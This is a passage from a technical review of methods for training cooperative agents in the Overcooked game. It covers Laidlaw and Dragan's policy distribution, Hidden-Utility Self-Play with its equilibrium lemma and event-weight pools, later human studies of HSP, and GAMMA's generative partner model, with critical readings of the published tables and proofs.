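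They therefore removed the "stay" actions and scored the models only on the rest. The version without reward now predicted poorly, and Boltzmann rationality did better than before, though still worse than the clone and the policy distribution. So some of Boltzmann rationality's error in the main test came from failing to predict pauses, which a single waiting rate might have fixed. The remaining gap is better evidence that people's other habits are predictable too. With "stay" actions removed, the policy distribution's most likely choice was right slightly less often than the clone's.

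Laidlaw and Dragan also give one example from each layout where a person returned to the same state several times and repeated the same poor move. The policy distribution came to predict that move, while Boltzmann rationality kept predicting a different one. The examples were selected, but they show the mechanism working on real play.

The prediction results also depended on assuming that people play consistently. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 instead of 0.2 made the transformer's predictions worse on all three layouts. A simpler adaptation method, which started with an untrained clone and updated it after every step of the game, also generally did worse than the policy distribution. Adapting to one person during a game seems to work better when the model starts out predicting competent play.

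### Training a cooperator with it

To train a cooperative agent, Laidlaw and Dragan paired it in each training game with a different policy drawn from the distribution. They compared it with agents trained through self-play, alongside a Boltzmann-rational partner, or alongside a clone (PPO-BC), and also with the clone itself. Each agent played 1,000 games in each starting position with a human proxy.

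PPO-BC beat both self-play and the clone on every layout. Agents trained with Boltzmann-rational partners tended to do badly. Agents trained with the policy distribution did consistently better and came close to PPO-BC's performance. They did not beat PPO-BC on Forced Coordination, which may be related to the clone's slightly more accurate predictions of actions other than "stay".

The comparison did not include FCP, which trains with a varied pool of partners. Laidlaw and Dragan describe their distribution as essentially an infinite population, so some of the benefit could come from variety alone. Testing whether consistent, nearly optimal habits are the right kind of variety would require comparing the two methods with the same partners.

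An agent with memory should have done better still, since it could learn its partner's habits and adjust to them. Laidlaw and Dragan first trained such an agent directly with PPO, but it performed poorly. They then gave the agent the internal state of a network that had already learned to predict partners' behavior from their past actions. Training became more stable, but the agent with memory scored about the same as the one without, despite training for twice as many rounds.

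They suspect that the difficulty of training was the cause. Memory may also have been of little use in this test. The proxy is a clone without memory that blends several players' habits, so its past actions probably predict its next ones less well than a real person's would. A 400-step game also leaves the agent little time to use what it has learned.

More recent agents suggest that adapting to a partner can help with real people. *CooT* (2025) describes an agent that adjusts its behavior using a record of earlier play with its partner. In a study on Coordination Ring, each participant played 32 rounds with several agents. CooT was the favorite of 18 of the 36 participants and received the highest ratings for adaptivity. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) is closer to the policy distribution because it also learns a latent variable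 from simulated partners. It groups the partners into types, then compares a new partner's actions with what each type would do. In a modified version of Overcooked, its agent outperformed earlier methods when playing with people it had not played with before. These results make it less likely that adaptation itself is useless in Overcooked, though neither shows that memory would have helped Laidlaw and Dragan's agent.

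### What the model has to assume

The method requires a known reward, which is easy to specify in Overcooked because players get points for soup. A household robot, however, might not know whether someone wants the kitchen clean or dinner early. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest inferring a simple reward from a little data in other settings. They warn that a very flexible reward model would again require large datasets, since learning it amounts to imitation.

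Habits can be predicted without a reward. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) ask a language model to write short programs that could explain a person's recent actions, such as "move up if possible, otherwise down", and weight each program by how well it matches what the person did. Given 20 steps of a person's movement around a grid, their system, ROTE, predicted the person's next actions about as accurately as human observers did. But the people in this test were acting out routines from a list, so their behavior was unusually well suited to short programs. Human observers were still much better at predicting some tasks with a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. Jha and colleagues tested only prediction and did not train a cooperator.

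The policy distribution also assumes that people are close to optimal. A habit that is far from optimal starts with so little probability that a short game may not provide enough evidence for it, as in the last row of the commuter table. The model also doesn't cover someone who would rather block the agent than make soup, unless it represents the bias as a different goal, as Yu and colleagues do.

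Each policy also stays fixed for the whole game, so, like a clone, it never adjusts to its partner. When Laidlaw and Dragan trained the distribution, they gave both cooks the same $z$, so $J(\pi)$ measures how well a policy works with a partner who has the same habits. A policy can therefore have a high probability even if it would work badly with a partner who has different habits.

Laidlaw and Dragan tested the predictions on recordings of real people playing with each other, but the cooperators played only with the human proxy. Unlike the clones in the 2019 experiments, the proxy had no rule that made it move at random when stuck, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

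Laidlaw returned to recordings in later work on a Minecraft building game. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) compared eight human models, two of which knew the goal but had seen no human play. One of these two approximated Boltzmann rationality. Both predicted people poorly, with losses of 12.2 and 6.9 on people building alone, compared with 1.9 for the best clone. Both models also built too fast, finishing at least 99% of a house in ten minutes, compared with 80% for people and 41% for that clone.

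The researchers chose a model that combined piKL search, the human-regularized method from the Diplomacy and Hanabi work, with a clone trained on just 18 recorded sessions with five people. The combined model had a loss of 2.0 and finished 75% of a house in ten minutes. The clone predicted actions better when it had a memory of earlier ones, which supports the idea that people's past behavior helps predict their next actions. Real people needed fewer actions to build a house with an assistant trained using the combined model. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human assistant. The policy distribution was not among the eight models, so the study doesn't show whether it could have replaced the 18 recorded sessions.

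## Treating human biases as hidden rewards

Yu and colleagues designed an Overcooked kitchen called Distant Tomato, where the cooks can make onion soup or tomato soup for 20 points each. Tomato soup cooks in half the time, but the tomatoes are so far away that onion soup is faster overall. A soup that mixes the two is worth nothing. When the researchers trained an FCP pool in this kitchen, every agent settled on onion soup, so the cooperator trained with that pool had no practice with a partner who cooks tomatoes. When it then played with a person who put tomatoes in a pot, it added onions and spoiled the soup.

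A larger FCP pool would probably have had the same gap. Its agents differ in skill and arbitrary habits, but they all learn from the game's score, and cooking tomatoes lowers that score.

Yu and colleagues instead train each simulated partner with its own hidden reward, which the cooperator can't see. This reward may encourage the partner to carry tomatoes or to leave the onions to someone else. The method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), uses no recordings of people.

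### The game and its equilibrium

A hidden-utility game has a separate reward for each player. The cooperator plays $\pi_a$ and earns the task reward $R_t$, which in Overcooked is the score. The simulated human plays $\pi_w$ and earns the hidden reward $R_w$. Write $J(\pi_a, \pi_w \mid R)$ for the expected total of reward $R$ when the two play together. A pair $(\pi_a^*, \pi_w^*)$ is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing its own policy:

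$$\begin{aligned}
J(\pi_a^*, \pi_w^* \mid R_w) &\ge J(\pi_a^*, \pi_w \mid R_w) \quad \text{for every } \pi_w,\\
J(\pi_a^*, \pi_w^* \mid R_t) &\ge J(\pi_a, \pi_w^* \mid R_t) \quad \text{for every } \pi_a.
\end{aligned}$$

The theory rests on a lemma that for any policy $\pi$, there is a hidden reward for which the simulated human plays $\pi$ in some equilibrium. A policy here depends only on the current state, so the lemma covers every person who doesn't adapt during the game.

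The lemma supports the method less than it appears to, because a trivial reward already satisfies it. If $R_w$ is the same at every step, whatever happens, then every policy gives the simulated human the same total reward, and no change of policy can increase it. Both conditions therefore hold for any $\pi$ paired with the cooperator's best response to it, whether $\pi$ describes a tomato cook, an expert, or someone who walks into walls all game.

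The proof in the appendix rules out this shortcut, but only by changing the game. It adds a bonus of $\alpha$ times the entropy of the player's policy at each step, which the definition of the equilibrium above does not include. With the bonus, a constant reward makes uniformly random play the only best choice. The proof then works backwards from $\pi$ to a reward that makes $\pi$ optimal. The simplest reward that fits its construction is $R_w(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)$. If the simulated human considers some other policy $\pi'$, its expected reward plus bonus in state $s$ is

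$$\sum_a \pi'(a \mid s)\,\alpha\log \pi(a \mid s) + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}\big(\pi'(\cdot \mid s)\big) = -\alpha\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi' \,\|\, \pi\big),$$

which is highest, at zero, when $\pi' = \pi$. For someone who makes their usual move 90% of the time and an alternative 10% of the time, with $\alpha = 1$, this reward pays $-0.11$ for the usual move and $-2.30$ for the other. It is the person's policy written in different units, and nobody could write it down without already knowing how the person plays. (It also needs every action to have some probability, since the logarithm of zero is infinite.)

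A theorem extends the lemma from one person to a population. For any margin, however small, there is a distribution over hidden rewards such that the cooperator that does best against it scores within that margin of the best possible average with real people. The proof rounds human policies to a fine grid, gives each grid policy its own hidden reward, and sets that reward's probability to the chance that a real person plays roughly that way. The right distribution over rewards therefore depends on $P_H$, the distribution of human policies, which is unknown.

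Mathematically, then, hidden rewards can express any fixed way of playing, but this does not show that they make human play easier to predict. The method also assumes that a few kinds of event are enough to describe what people prefer in Overcooked, and it depends on which equilibrium training finds. In Coordination Ring, for example, the same hidden reward may allow both a clockwise and an anticlockwise equilibrium, and each training run reaches only one.

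### From weights to a pool of cooks

Yu and colleagues restrict the hidden rewards to weighted sums of game events,

$$R_w(s, a_1, a_2) = \sum_j w_j\, \phi_j(s, a_1, a_2),$$

where $\phi_j$ records whether event $j$ happened at this step. They draw each weight at random from a short list set by hand. These are the lists for Asymmetric Advantages, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit:

| Event | Possible weights |
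|---|---|
| Taking an onion from the dispenser | −10, 0, 10 |
| Taking a dish from the dispenser | 0, 10 |
| Picking up a finished soup from the pot | −10, 0, 10 |
| Putting an onion in the pot | −10, 0, 10 |
| Delivering a soup | −10, 0 |
| The game's own score | 0, 1 |

The lists allow 216 combinations. Weights of −10 for putting onions in the pot, 10 for picking up soup and 1 for the score should produce a cook who leaves the onions to its partner and serves the soup its partner makes. Half of the combinations give the score no weight. One sets every weight to zero, which again makes the reward constant, so training could produce almost any behavior.

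For each draw, the researchers train a pair of agents together with a multi-agent version of PPO. The biased partner learns from the hidden reward, and the other agent learns from the score. They keep the biased partner for the pool.

They train 36 biased partners this way, but different weights often lead to the same behavior, so they filter the results. For each partner $i$ they measure $EC_k^{(i)}$, the average number of times event $k$ happens in a game. The distance between two partners is

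$$d(i,j) = \sum_k \frac{\big|EC_k^{(i)} - EC_k^{(j)}\big|}{\max_m EC_k^{(m)}},$$

where dividing by the largest count stops common events from dominating. The filter starts with a partner chosen at random, then repeatedly adds whichever remaining partner has the largest total distance from those already chosen.

Take three partners and two events. In an average game, partner A puts 30 onions in pots and delivers no soup, B puts in 24 and delivers 2, and C puts in 3 and delivers 10. The largest counts are 30 and 10, so the distances are

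$$\begin{aligned}
d(A,B) &= 6/30 + 2/10 = 0.4,\\
d(A,C) &= 27/30 + 10/10 = 1.9,\\
d(B,C) &= 21/30 + 8/10 = 1.5.
\end{aligned}$$

If the filter starts with A and can keep two partners, it adds C and drops B, which is mostly a slower version of A. The distance would be zero between two cooks who do the same jobs equally often but circle the kitchen in opposite directions. The filter could therefore drop one of them, even though a teammate has to treat them very differently.

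The filter keeps 18 of the 36 biased partners, and these make up half of the final pool. The other half consists of three snapshots from each of six MEP agents, all trained on the game's score. The cooperator, which has a memory of the current game, then trains for 100 million steps with partners drawn at random from this pool.

Training with such different partners is unstable. With 50 or 100 games running in parallel, it became erratic, and in three layouts it broke down altogether. The researchers ran 300 instead, so that each update averaged over more kinds of partner.

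### What the filter and the MEP agents contribute

Yu and colleagues tested two variations of the pool, pairing the resulting cooperators with clones of human players. The scores below average the two starting positions:

| Training pool | Pool size | Asymmetric Advantages | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 filtered biased partners, 18 MEP policies | 36 | 258.7 | 160.3 | 107.0 |
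| All 36 biased partners, no MEP | 36 | 264.1 | 157.6 | 97.2 |
| All 36 biased partners, 18 MEP policies | 54 | 260.3 | 138.9 | 84.4 |

They conclude that MEP agents help in the more complicated Counter Circuit and that duplicate partners hurt. The full method scores best in two of the three kitchens, but the table does not fit this explanation well. The two variations have the same number of unfiltered biased partners, and the one that adds MEP agents scored 19 points lower in Coordination Ring and 13 points lower in Counter Circuit. If duplicates were the main problem, the pool without MEP should have done worse, because duplicates make up a larger share of it.

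Pool size may also be a cause, since the 54-policy pool spread the same amount of training over more partners. But doubling the pool from 36 to 72 made little difference to FCP and MEP. A pool of 36 filtered biased partners without MEP would have helped to separate these effects, but the variations did not include one.

### Clones and scripted partners

The main comparison was with FCP, MEP and TrajDiv. TrajDiv rewards the agents in a pool for producing trajectories that differ from one another's. All four methods used a pool of 36 policies and trained the cooperator for the same amount of time.

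With clones, HSP led in only one kitchen, Asymmetric Advantages, where it averaged 258.7 points and MEP averaged 247.6. In Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, it was about three points behind MEP. These gaps are much smaller than the effect of careful implementation. The best earlier results with the same clones in Counter Circuit were about 55 points, while Yu and colleagues got 110 from their version of MEP. Their changes included giving the cooperator a memory and having it learn from many partners in each update.

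The clones miss much of the range of human play, so the researchers also hand-coded partners with strong habits. One kind puts onions or tomatoes in the pots and does nothing else useful. Another leaves onions or dishes all over the counters. A third spends half its time filling pots and half delivering soup. When a scripted partner can't do its usual job, it moves to a random empty spot.

| Layout | Scripted partner | FCP | MEP | TrajDiv | HSP |
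|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | Puts onions in pots | 334.8 | 330.5 | 323.6 | 376.8 |
| Coordination Ring | Leaves onions on counters | 109.1 | 124.0 | 116.9 | 121.2 |
| Counter Circuit | Leaves dishes on counters | 57.0 | 53.0 | 57.2 | 78.5 |
| Distant Tomato | Puts tomatoes in pots | 15.6 | 20.1 | 23.3 | 277.9 |
| Distant Tomato | Puts tomatoes in pots and delivers | 177.9 | 180.4 | 164.8 | 234.6 |
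| Many Orders | Puts tomatoes in pots and delivers | 329.1 | 328.1 | 295.7 | 324.5 |

With the tomato cook as a partner in Distant Tomato, HSP delivered about fourteen soups per game, while the other three methods, which use pools trained on the score, each delivered about one. The gap shrinks when the partner also delivers soup, because it can rescue some of the pots itself.

The researchers checked that none of the scripted partners was in HSP's pool. By their distance measure, the scripts in Distant Tomato were much further from their nearest neighbor (1.90 on average) than the biased partners were (0.70). But the pool contained the same preference. In this kitchen, the possible weights were 0, 10 and 20 for taking a tomato and −5, 0 and 5 for taking an onion. Two-thirds of the draws therefore rewarded picking up tomatoes, and none penalized it. The test shows that HSP can prepare a cooperator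 for a bias that its designers thought of. It doesn't measure how many people have that bias, or test biases missing from the lists.

### Sixty volunteers

Yu and colleagues recruited 60 people, more than 90% of whom had never played Overcooked, and assigned 12 to each of five kitchens. In a warm-up stage, each person played freely with all four agents, with no time limit, and ranked them by helpfulness. Each person then played 24 games, trying to score as high as possible. The agents waited seven steps before each move, because people in earlier trials disliked having partners who worked so fast that there was little left for them to do.

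In the warm-up rankings, people preferred HSP to every other agent in four kitchens. In Coordination Ring they ranked MEP above HSP, although their comments described HSP as the only agent that would make way once two cooks were stuck. Preference here is the share of people who ranked one agent higher minus the share who ranked it lower. These margins are rough because each kitchen had only 12 people, so one person reversing their ranking moves the result by about 17 percentage points.

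The scores from the second stage, averaged over both starting positions, were as follows:

| Layout | FCP | MEP | TrajDiv | HSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 330.3 | 327.0 | 323.9 | 327.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 182.9 | 188.5 | 180.8 | 187.2 |
| Counter Circuit | 123.0 | 135.7 | 108.8 | 156.6 |
| Distant Tomato | 335.9 | 327.9 | 321.6 | 318.8 |
| Many Orders | 316.8 | 320.6 | 323.5 | 382.5 |

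(In Asymmetric Advantages, the published figures for TrajDiv and HSP in one position are identical, down to the standard deviation, so one of them may be a copying error.)

HSP clearly led in Counter Circuit and Many Orders. In Counter Circuit, it passed onions across the middle counter more often than the other agents. Many Orders has three pots, one in the middle of the kitchen. The other agents mostly used the pot in front of them and collected between 1.3 and 2.0 soups per game from the middle pot, while HSP collected 5.6.

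Using all three pots is good play, and neither gain really comes from accommodating a partner's unusual preferences. A plausible explanation is that biased partners fill pots and leave items on counters where expert partners wouldn't, so the cooperator learns to use them. If so, the gains come from having varied partners, and hidden rewards are one way to create that variety.

In Distant Tomato, the kitchen that motivated the method, HSP had the lowest average score. The differences are small compared with the variation between games, so HSP may not be worse, but its huge advantage with the scripted tomato cook is gone. One reason is that people trying to score high have little reason to insist on tomatoes. The agents rarely put the wrong ingredient into a pot that already had tomatoes (about 0.4 times per game with the other methods and 0.21 with HSP). Only HSP ever added a tomato to such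 a pot, 1.41 times per game. This helps a person who wants tomato soup, but tomato soup is slower to make.

Yu and colleagues argue that human feedback matters more than the score here, since a person with a strong preference may not be playing for points. That is a reasonable view of what an assistant should do, but HSP still rewards the cooperator only for the score, not for satisfying its partner's hidden reward. The cooperator finishes the tomato soup because a pot with tomatoes in it is worth 20 points if completed properly. If it could score more by getting in the tomato cook's way, training would favor that.

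### What the hidden rewards leave out

Someone has to choose the events, which limits the biases the partners can have. The event lists include nothing about where a cook walks or how long it waits. Pauses make up more than half of recorded human actions, though, and the main difficulty in Coordination Ring is agreeing on which direction to circle. A hidden reward can produce a partner who waits or keeps circling in one direction, but only as a side effect of rewarding something else.

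Yu and colleagues also did not fit the weights to human data. A partner that gets 10 points for every dish it takes and nothing for the score is as likely to enter the initial pool as one that slightly prefers filling pots. In the Distant Tomato layout, a partner can even get 10 points for placing an ingredient that makes a pot worthless. Learning to cope with such partners is useful only if some people play like them. The researchers suggest extracting a prior distribution over rewards from human data, but the method would then lose the advantage of not needing such data.

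HSP also requires more computation than the other methods. Training 36 biased partners for 10 million steps each takes 360 million steps, and training the six MEP agents adds to that. The pools for FCP, MEP and TrajDiv each needed only 12 trained policies, because snapshots made up the rest. The whole process must be repeated for each new kitchen.

Finally, each biased partner's policy stays fixed, as the lemma assumes, so like a clone it never learns to adjust to the cooperator.

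### Other teams' tests of HSP

*ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses hidden rewards to build partners for testing agents rather than for training them. Its event lists include a small reward or penalty for standing still. It allows each partner at most three nonzero preferences and always includes some of the game's score in the reward, to avoid saboteurs. It also drops any candidate that can't deliver a soup even when paired with its own best response.

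They choose among the remaining partners by comparing the best responses to them. Two partners can behave very differently and still need the same help. For example, a cook who stands in a corner and one who rearranges dishes on a distant counter may both leave all the cooking to the agent. Partners with varied best responses are a harder test because an agent can't do well with all of them by always playing the same way. HSP's own filter compares only the partners' behavior, so it may keep several that train the cooperator to respond in the same way.

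On these tests, HSP ranked first among seven methods in 48% of comparisons, and MEP in 30%. But HSP trains with partners made in much the same way as the test partners. Wang and colleagues themselves warn that an evaluation is unreliable when the same method generates both training and test partners, and that warning applies here too.

Their study with people is more informative. It has valid data from 145 participants, who each played with seven agents in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. In the published ranking of five methods, HSP came first in Counter Circuit but third in Coordination Ring, behind MEP and FCP.

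*CooT*, whose agent adapts using records of earlier games with the same partner, also compares HSP with MEP. With simulated partners trained on hidden rewards, HSP averaged 56.2 points across five kitchens and MEP averaged 41.8. But when the agents played with 36 people in Coordination Ring, HSP scored below MEP and the other two agents.

The biased partners didn't necessarily cause that result. CooT's own agent learned entirely from games between 36 of HSP's biased partners and agents trained to respond to each of them, and it scored highest with people, at 63.5 points. It could use up to five earlier games, and people played eight rounds in a row with each agent. The same partners may therefore be more useful for training an agent that has time to recognize what kind of person it is playing with.

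Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, tested whether agents accept help from a partner scripted to put onions on the middle counter in Counter Circuit and leave the rest to the agent. HSP and FCP ignored every onion and scored zero, while MEP ignored 76% of them and scored 43.3.

This is hard to reconcile with the original results. Yu and colleagues had tested a very similar script in the same kitchen, one that places onions on the middle counter, and HSP averaged about 148 points with it. The scripts may differ in some important detail, or the agents may come from different training runs. Either way, results from one trained copy of HSP may not predict how another will perform.

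Biswas and colleagues also ran a study with 31 people after a small pilot. In Counter Circuit, HSP averaged 41.1 points, compared with 76.2 for COLE, a method that keeps adding agents to its pool to deal with partners that don't work well together. HSP had outscored COLE 160 to 100 when the partner was a model cloned from human play. In Forced Coordination, HSP had the highest score with people.

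Here are all four studies' results with people. The game settings differ between studies, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Study | People | Layout | HSP | MEP | FCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 12 | Coordination Ring | 187.2 | 188.5 | 182.9 |
| Wang and colleagues | 145 | Coordination Ring | third | first | second |
| *CooT* | 36 | Coordination Ring | 40.5 | 53.0 | not tested |
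| Yu and colleagues | 12 | Counter Circuit | 156.6 | 135.7 | 123.0 |
| Wang and colleagues | 145 | Counter Circuit | first | third | second |
| Biswas and colleagues | 31 | Counter Circuit | 41.1 | 50.0 | 22.6 |
| Biswas and colleagues | 31 | Forced Coordination | 60.6 | 44.1 | 35.3 |

MEP was ahead in Coordination Ring every time, though only barely in the original study. The gap in the event lists may explain this. If hidden rewards don't produce partners that stick to one direction, that variety has to come from the MEP half of HSP's pool, and in the original study HSP had only half as many MEP agents as MEP itself. None of the studies tested this explanation.

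In Counter Circuit, HSP beat MEP in two of three studies, including the largest. This is fairly good evidence of an advantage in that kitchen, but the advantage doesn't hold in every kitchen or for every trained copy. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, one of the newest human studies, tested its agents with 73 people but did not include HSP among the baselines, so it doesn't help settle the question.

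Changing the cooperator's reward as well as the partner's may help. Biswas and colleagues gave cooperators a bonus for handovers that ended in a delivered soup. In early trials with FCP, MEP and HSP, the number of useful handovers rose during training and the game score stayed about the same. They have not reported how these agents perform with people.

### Writing partners as programs, or learning their rewards

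Event-based rewards have become a common way to make test partners. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) takes the event set from ZSC-Eval and draws 60 candidate partners for a version of Overcooked where cooks see only part of the kitchen. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) also tests its agents with partners trained on different reward functions.

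Rewards are an indirect way to produce a behavior, though. A partner that gets points for taking dishes might help to serve soup or just cover the counters with plates. *PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) compared using rewards with programming the behavior directly. A language model generated styles of play, such as a cook who specializes in filling pots, and turned each description into a short program that chooses the partner's actions. Another model judged from trial games whether the partner was behaving as described, and the first model revised the program until the partner passed or the attempts ran out.

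The researchers also had a language model write a reward function for each of the same descriptions, then trained partners on those rewards. In Overcooked, the programs followed their descriptions in 63% of trial games, compared with 41% for the reward-trained partners. Cooperators trained with the programs also scored higher with unfamiliar scripted partners in all four games tested. Because these rewards came from a language model rather than HSP's lists, the result doesn't show that HSP's partners would do equally badly. HSP's partners also don't need to match a description, only to differ in useful ways.

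Teiletche and colleagues also varied the number of distinct styles in the pool. With one or two styles, every cooperator failed completely with at least one of the scripted test partners. With three or more, the worst score rose sharply, and the average score improved little beyond four. Four styles is far fewer than HSP's 18 biased partners, but the study used only four test partners in Overcooked, and real people are likely to vary more. The study had no human participants and did not use HSP as a baseline.

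Another option is to learn the rewards from what players do. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a kitchen with three chefs, two of whom work each shift. Its method uses their recorded behavior to separate what each chef wants from how much that chef cares about a colleague's reward. A chef who keeps blocking the stove might have an odd goal of their own or might be trying to annoy a particular colleague, and seeing the same chef with different colleagues helps to tell these apart. The researchers could then build an AI partner for chef 2 that maximizes

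$$\hat r_1 + \lambda\, \hat r_2,$$

where $\hat r_1$ is the reward they inferred for the chef it replaces, $\hat r_2$ is the one they inferred for chef 2, and $\lambda$ sets how altruistic the partner is. Unlike HSP's cooperator, this partner does gain from giving its teammate what the teammate wants. As $\lambda$ increased, the remaining chef did better, even when the method had less data to learn from. With a competing method that did not separate the rewards properly, a partner meant to be kinder sometimes left the chef worse off.

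The chefs in this test were simulated, and the researchers knew their true rewards. Applying the idea to HSP would mean inferring event weights from recorded human play and drawing the training partners from those weights. Nobody appears to have published that experiment.

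## Generating many human-like partners from recorded play

Hidden rewards describe a partner by the events it gets points for, so someone first has to guess which events people care about. A generative model avoids that guess by learning a range of playing styles from recorded games and producing new players in those styles. Liang, Chen and colleagues used this idea in GAMMA (*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, 2024), which can learn from games between people, between simulated agents, or both.

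### From a game to a style and back

GAMMA uses a variational autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks trained together. The encoder takes a recorded game and outputs a narrow bell-shaped distribution over styles, because one game never identifies a player's style exactly. Each style $z$ is a list of 16 numbers. Given $z$ and everything the player has seen and done so far, the decoder outputs the probability of each possible next action.

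Once these networks are ready, the cooperator trains with partners that the decoder plays. At the start of each episode, the program draws a new $z$ from a standard bell curve in 16 dimensions, written $\mathcal N(0,I)$. The decoder plays with that $z$ for the whole game, and PPO adjusts the cooperator to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal N(0,I)}\big[J(\pi_C,\pi_z)\big],$$

where $\pi_C$ is the cooperator and $\pi_z$ is the partner with style $z$. The FCP pool in these experiments holds 24 fixed policies, while the decoder supplies a new partner every episode. Laidlaw and Dragan's policy distribution also selects a partner with a random $z$, but it learns what each $z$ does from the game's reward, and GAMMA learns it from recorded play.

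To train the two networks, Liang and colleagues want the recorded actions to be likely when averaged over all styles. Write $h_t$ for what the player has seen and done up to step $t$. For one game, the quantity to increase is

$$\log\, \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal N(0,I)}\Big[\prod_t p_\theta(a_t\mid z,h_t)\Big].$$

Drawing styles at random is a hopeless way to estimate this average, because almost every style makes a particular game extremely unlikely. The encoder $q_\phi(z\mid\tau)$ solves this by proposing styles that fit the game $\tau$. Training then maximizes

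$$\mathcal L(\theta,\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q_\phi(z\mid\tau)}\Big[\sum_t \log p_\theta(a_t\mid z,h_t)\Big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(q_\phi(z\mid\tau)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big),$$

averaged over the recorded games. When $\beta=1$, this is never larger than the quantity above, so increasing it pushes that quantity up from below. (The paper prints a plus sign before the KL term. That must be a slip, since it would reward the encoder for placing styles as far from the bell curve as possible.)

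The first term is the behavior cloning objective with a style added. The KL term keeps the encoded styles close to the bell curve from which the program later draws partners. Without this term, the encoder could place each game in its own distant region of the space, and a random $z$ would fall where the decoder had no training. If the KL penalty is too strong, the encoder produces the same output for every game and $z$ carries no information.

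Liang and colleagues raised $\beta$ gradually and nearly always aimed for a KL divergence of 32, or 2 for each of the 16 numbers. If the encoded games together follow the bell curve, a value of 2 means that the encoder places each number to within about $e^{-2}\approx0.14$ times the spread across all games, which is precise enough to separate many styles.

For each simulated pool, the networks learned from 100,000 games between its members. Liang and colleagues cut the games into pieces of 100 steps, about 15 seconds of play, which is long enough to show a preferred route but may be too short to show a slower habit, such as switching jobs halfway through the game.

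### A style with two numbers

Suppose that $z$ has only two numbers, and that in Coordination Ring $z_1$ sets the partner's direction and $z_2$ sets its job. The partner goes clockwise on any trip with probability $1/(1+e^{-4z_1})$. When an onion and a dish would both be useful, it fetches the onion with probability $1/(1+e^{-3z_2})$.

| Style $(z_1, z_2)$ | Goes clockwise | Fetches the onion |
|---|---|---|
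| (1, 1) | 98% | 95% |
| (1, −1) | 98% | 5% |
| (−1, 1) | 2% | 95% |
| (0, 0) | 50% | 50% |

A single clone without memory, trained on an even mixture of such players, chooses each direction with 50% probability on every trip. It goes the same way on five trips in a row only 6% of the time. The partner at (1, 1) goes clockwise on all five trips 91% of the time. Averaged over the bell curve, GAMMA's partners also go clockwise on half of their trips, so both models match the overall frequencies in the recordings. But only GAMMA's cooperator plays with partners that have stable habits, which it can learn to recognize and adapt to.

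A clone with memory could do some of this too, since it could repeat the direction of its last trip. GAMMA's decoder also has that kind of memory, but $z$ adds control over the partner by letting researchers choose a style, shift the whole distribution or search through it.

The last row of the table shows a weakness. The style (0, 0) lies halfway between two kinds of people and describes a cook who changes direction at random, though perhaps no real person plays this way. Training can narrow the region between the two kinds by making the switch between directions steeper, but it can't remove the region because the decoder's output changes continuously with $z$.

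In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained a version with a two-number $z$ on a much simpler game. Two players each pick a row or a column of a payoff table, and both receive the number in the cell where their choices meet. The networks learned from four policies that favored different cells. As the researchers moved $z$ across the plane, the decoder switched only among the cells that those policies used.

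That is reassuring for anyone worried that the decoder will invent absurd partners, but it fits less well with Liang and colleagues' claim that the model generates behavior far beyond its training data. They base this claim on a flattened map of the 16-dimensional space, where the generated partners cover a larger area than the agents in the original pool. The flattening method, t-SNE, keeps similar games close together but distorts areas, so the map can't show how much new behavior there is.

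### Moving the bell curve toward people

Liang and colleagues assume that researchers will have only 20 to 50 recorded human games. Like a clone, a generative model trained on so few games can break down in unfamiliar states. Simulated agents can supply unlimited games, but many of their styles are ones that no person would use. The human-adaptive version of GAMMA combines the two sources in three steps:

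1. Train the encoder and decoder on games between simulated agents from an MEP pool.
2. Continue training on the human games, which is called fine-tuning.
3. Encode the human games, average the resulting styles to get $\bar z$, and draw the cooperator's training partners from $\mathcal N(\bar z, I)$ instead of $\mathcal N(0, I)$.

In the two-number example, suppose the average style in the human games is (0.8, −0.5). Under the original bell curve, 50% of partners lean clockwise and 50% prefer onions. After the shift, 79% lean clockwise and 31% prefer onions. The cooperator gets more practice with common human habits but still meets partners with less common ones.

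The shift uses very little of the information in the human games because it moves the bell curve without narrowing it or splitting it in two. If half the people are at $z_1=1.5$ and the other half at $z_1=-1.5$, their average is zero and the sampling doesn't change. This is a milder form of the averaging problem that hurt the single clone. A mixture of several bell curves would preserve the two groups, but it would be hard to fit to a few dozen games in 16 dimensions.

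Results also depended on which networks were fine-tuned. In an early round of tests with people, Liang and colleagues compared adjusting only the decoder with adjusting both networks. Adjusting both raised the cooperator's average score from 83 to 92 on Counter Circuit but lowered it from 104 to 34 on a harder layout described below. They attribute the drop to overfitting, because the networks had too few human games on the harder layout. When they later tried a stronger KL penalty during fine-tuning, adjusting both networks worked about as well as adjusting only the decoder.

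### Eighty people and nine agents

Liang and colleagues recruited 80 people for the main study through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. About half described themselves as new to Overcooked. Each person played 60-second games with agents trained in nine ways, in random order, and rated each agent afterwards. The researchers trained five copies of each agent from different random starting points and picked one at random for each game.

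The study used the two layouts with the most ways to cooperate, Counter Circuit and Multi-strategy Counter. Multi-strategy Counter is a version of Counter Circuit where cooks can make onion soup or tomato soup, and putting the wrong ingredient in a pot can ruin the soup. The human recordings were 15 long games of Counter Circuit, from the 2019 dataset, and 38 short games of Multi-strategy Counter. Each set contains roughly 40 minutes of play.

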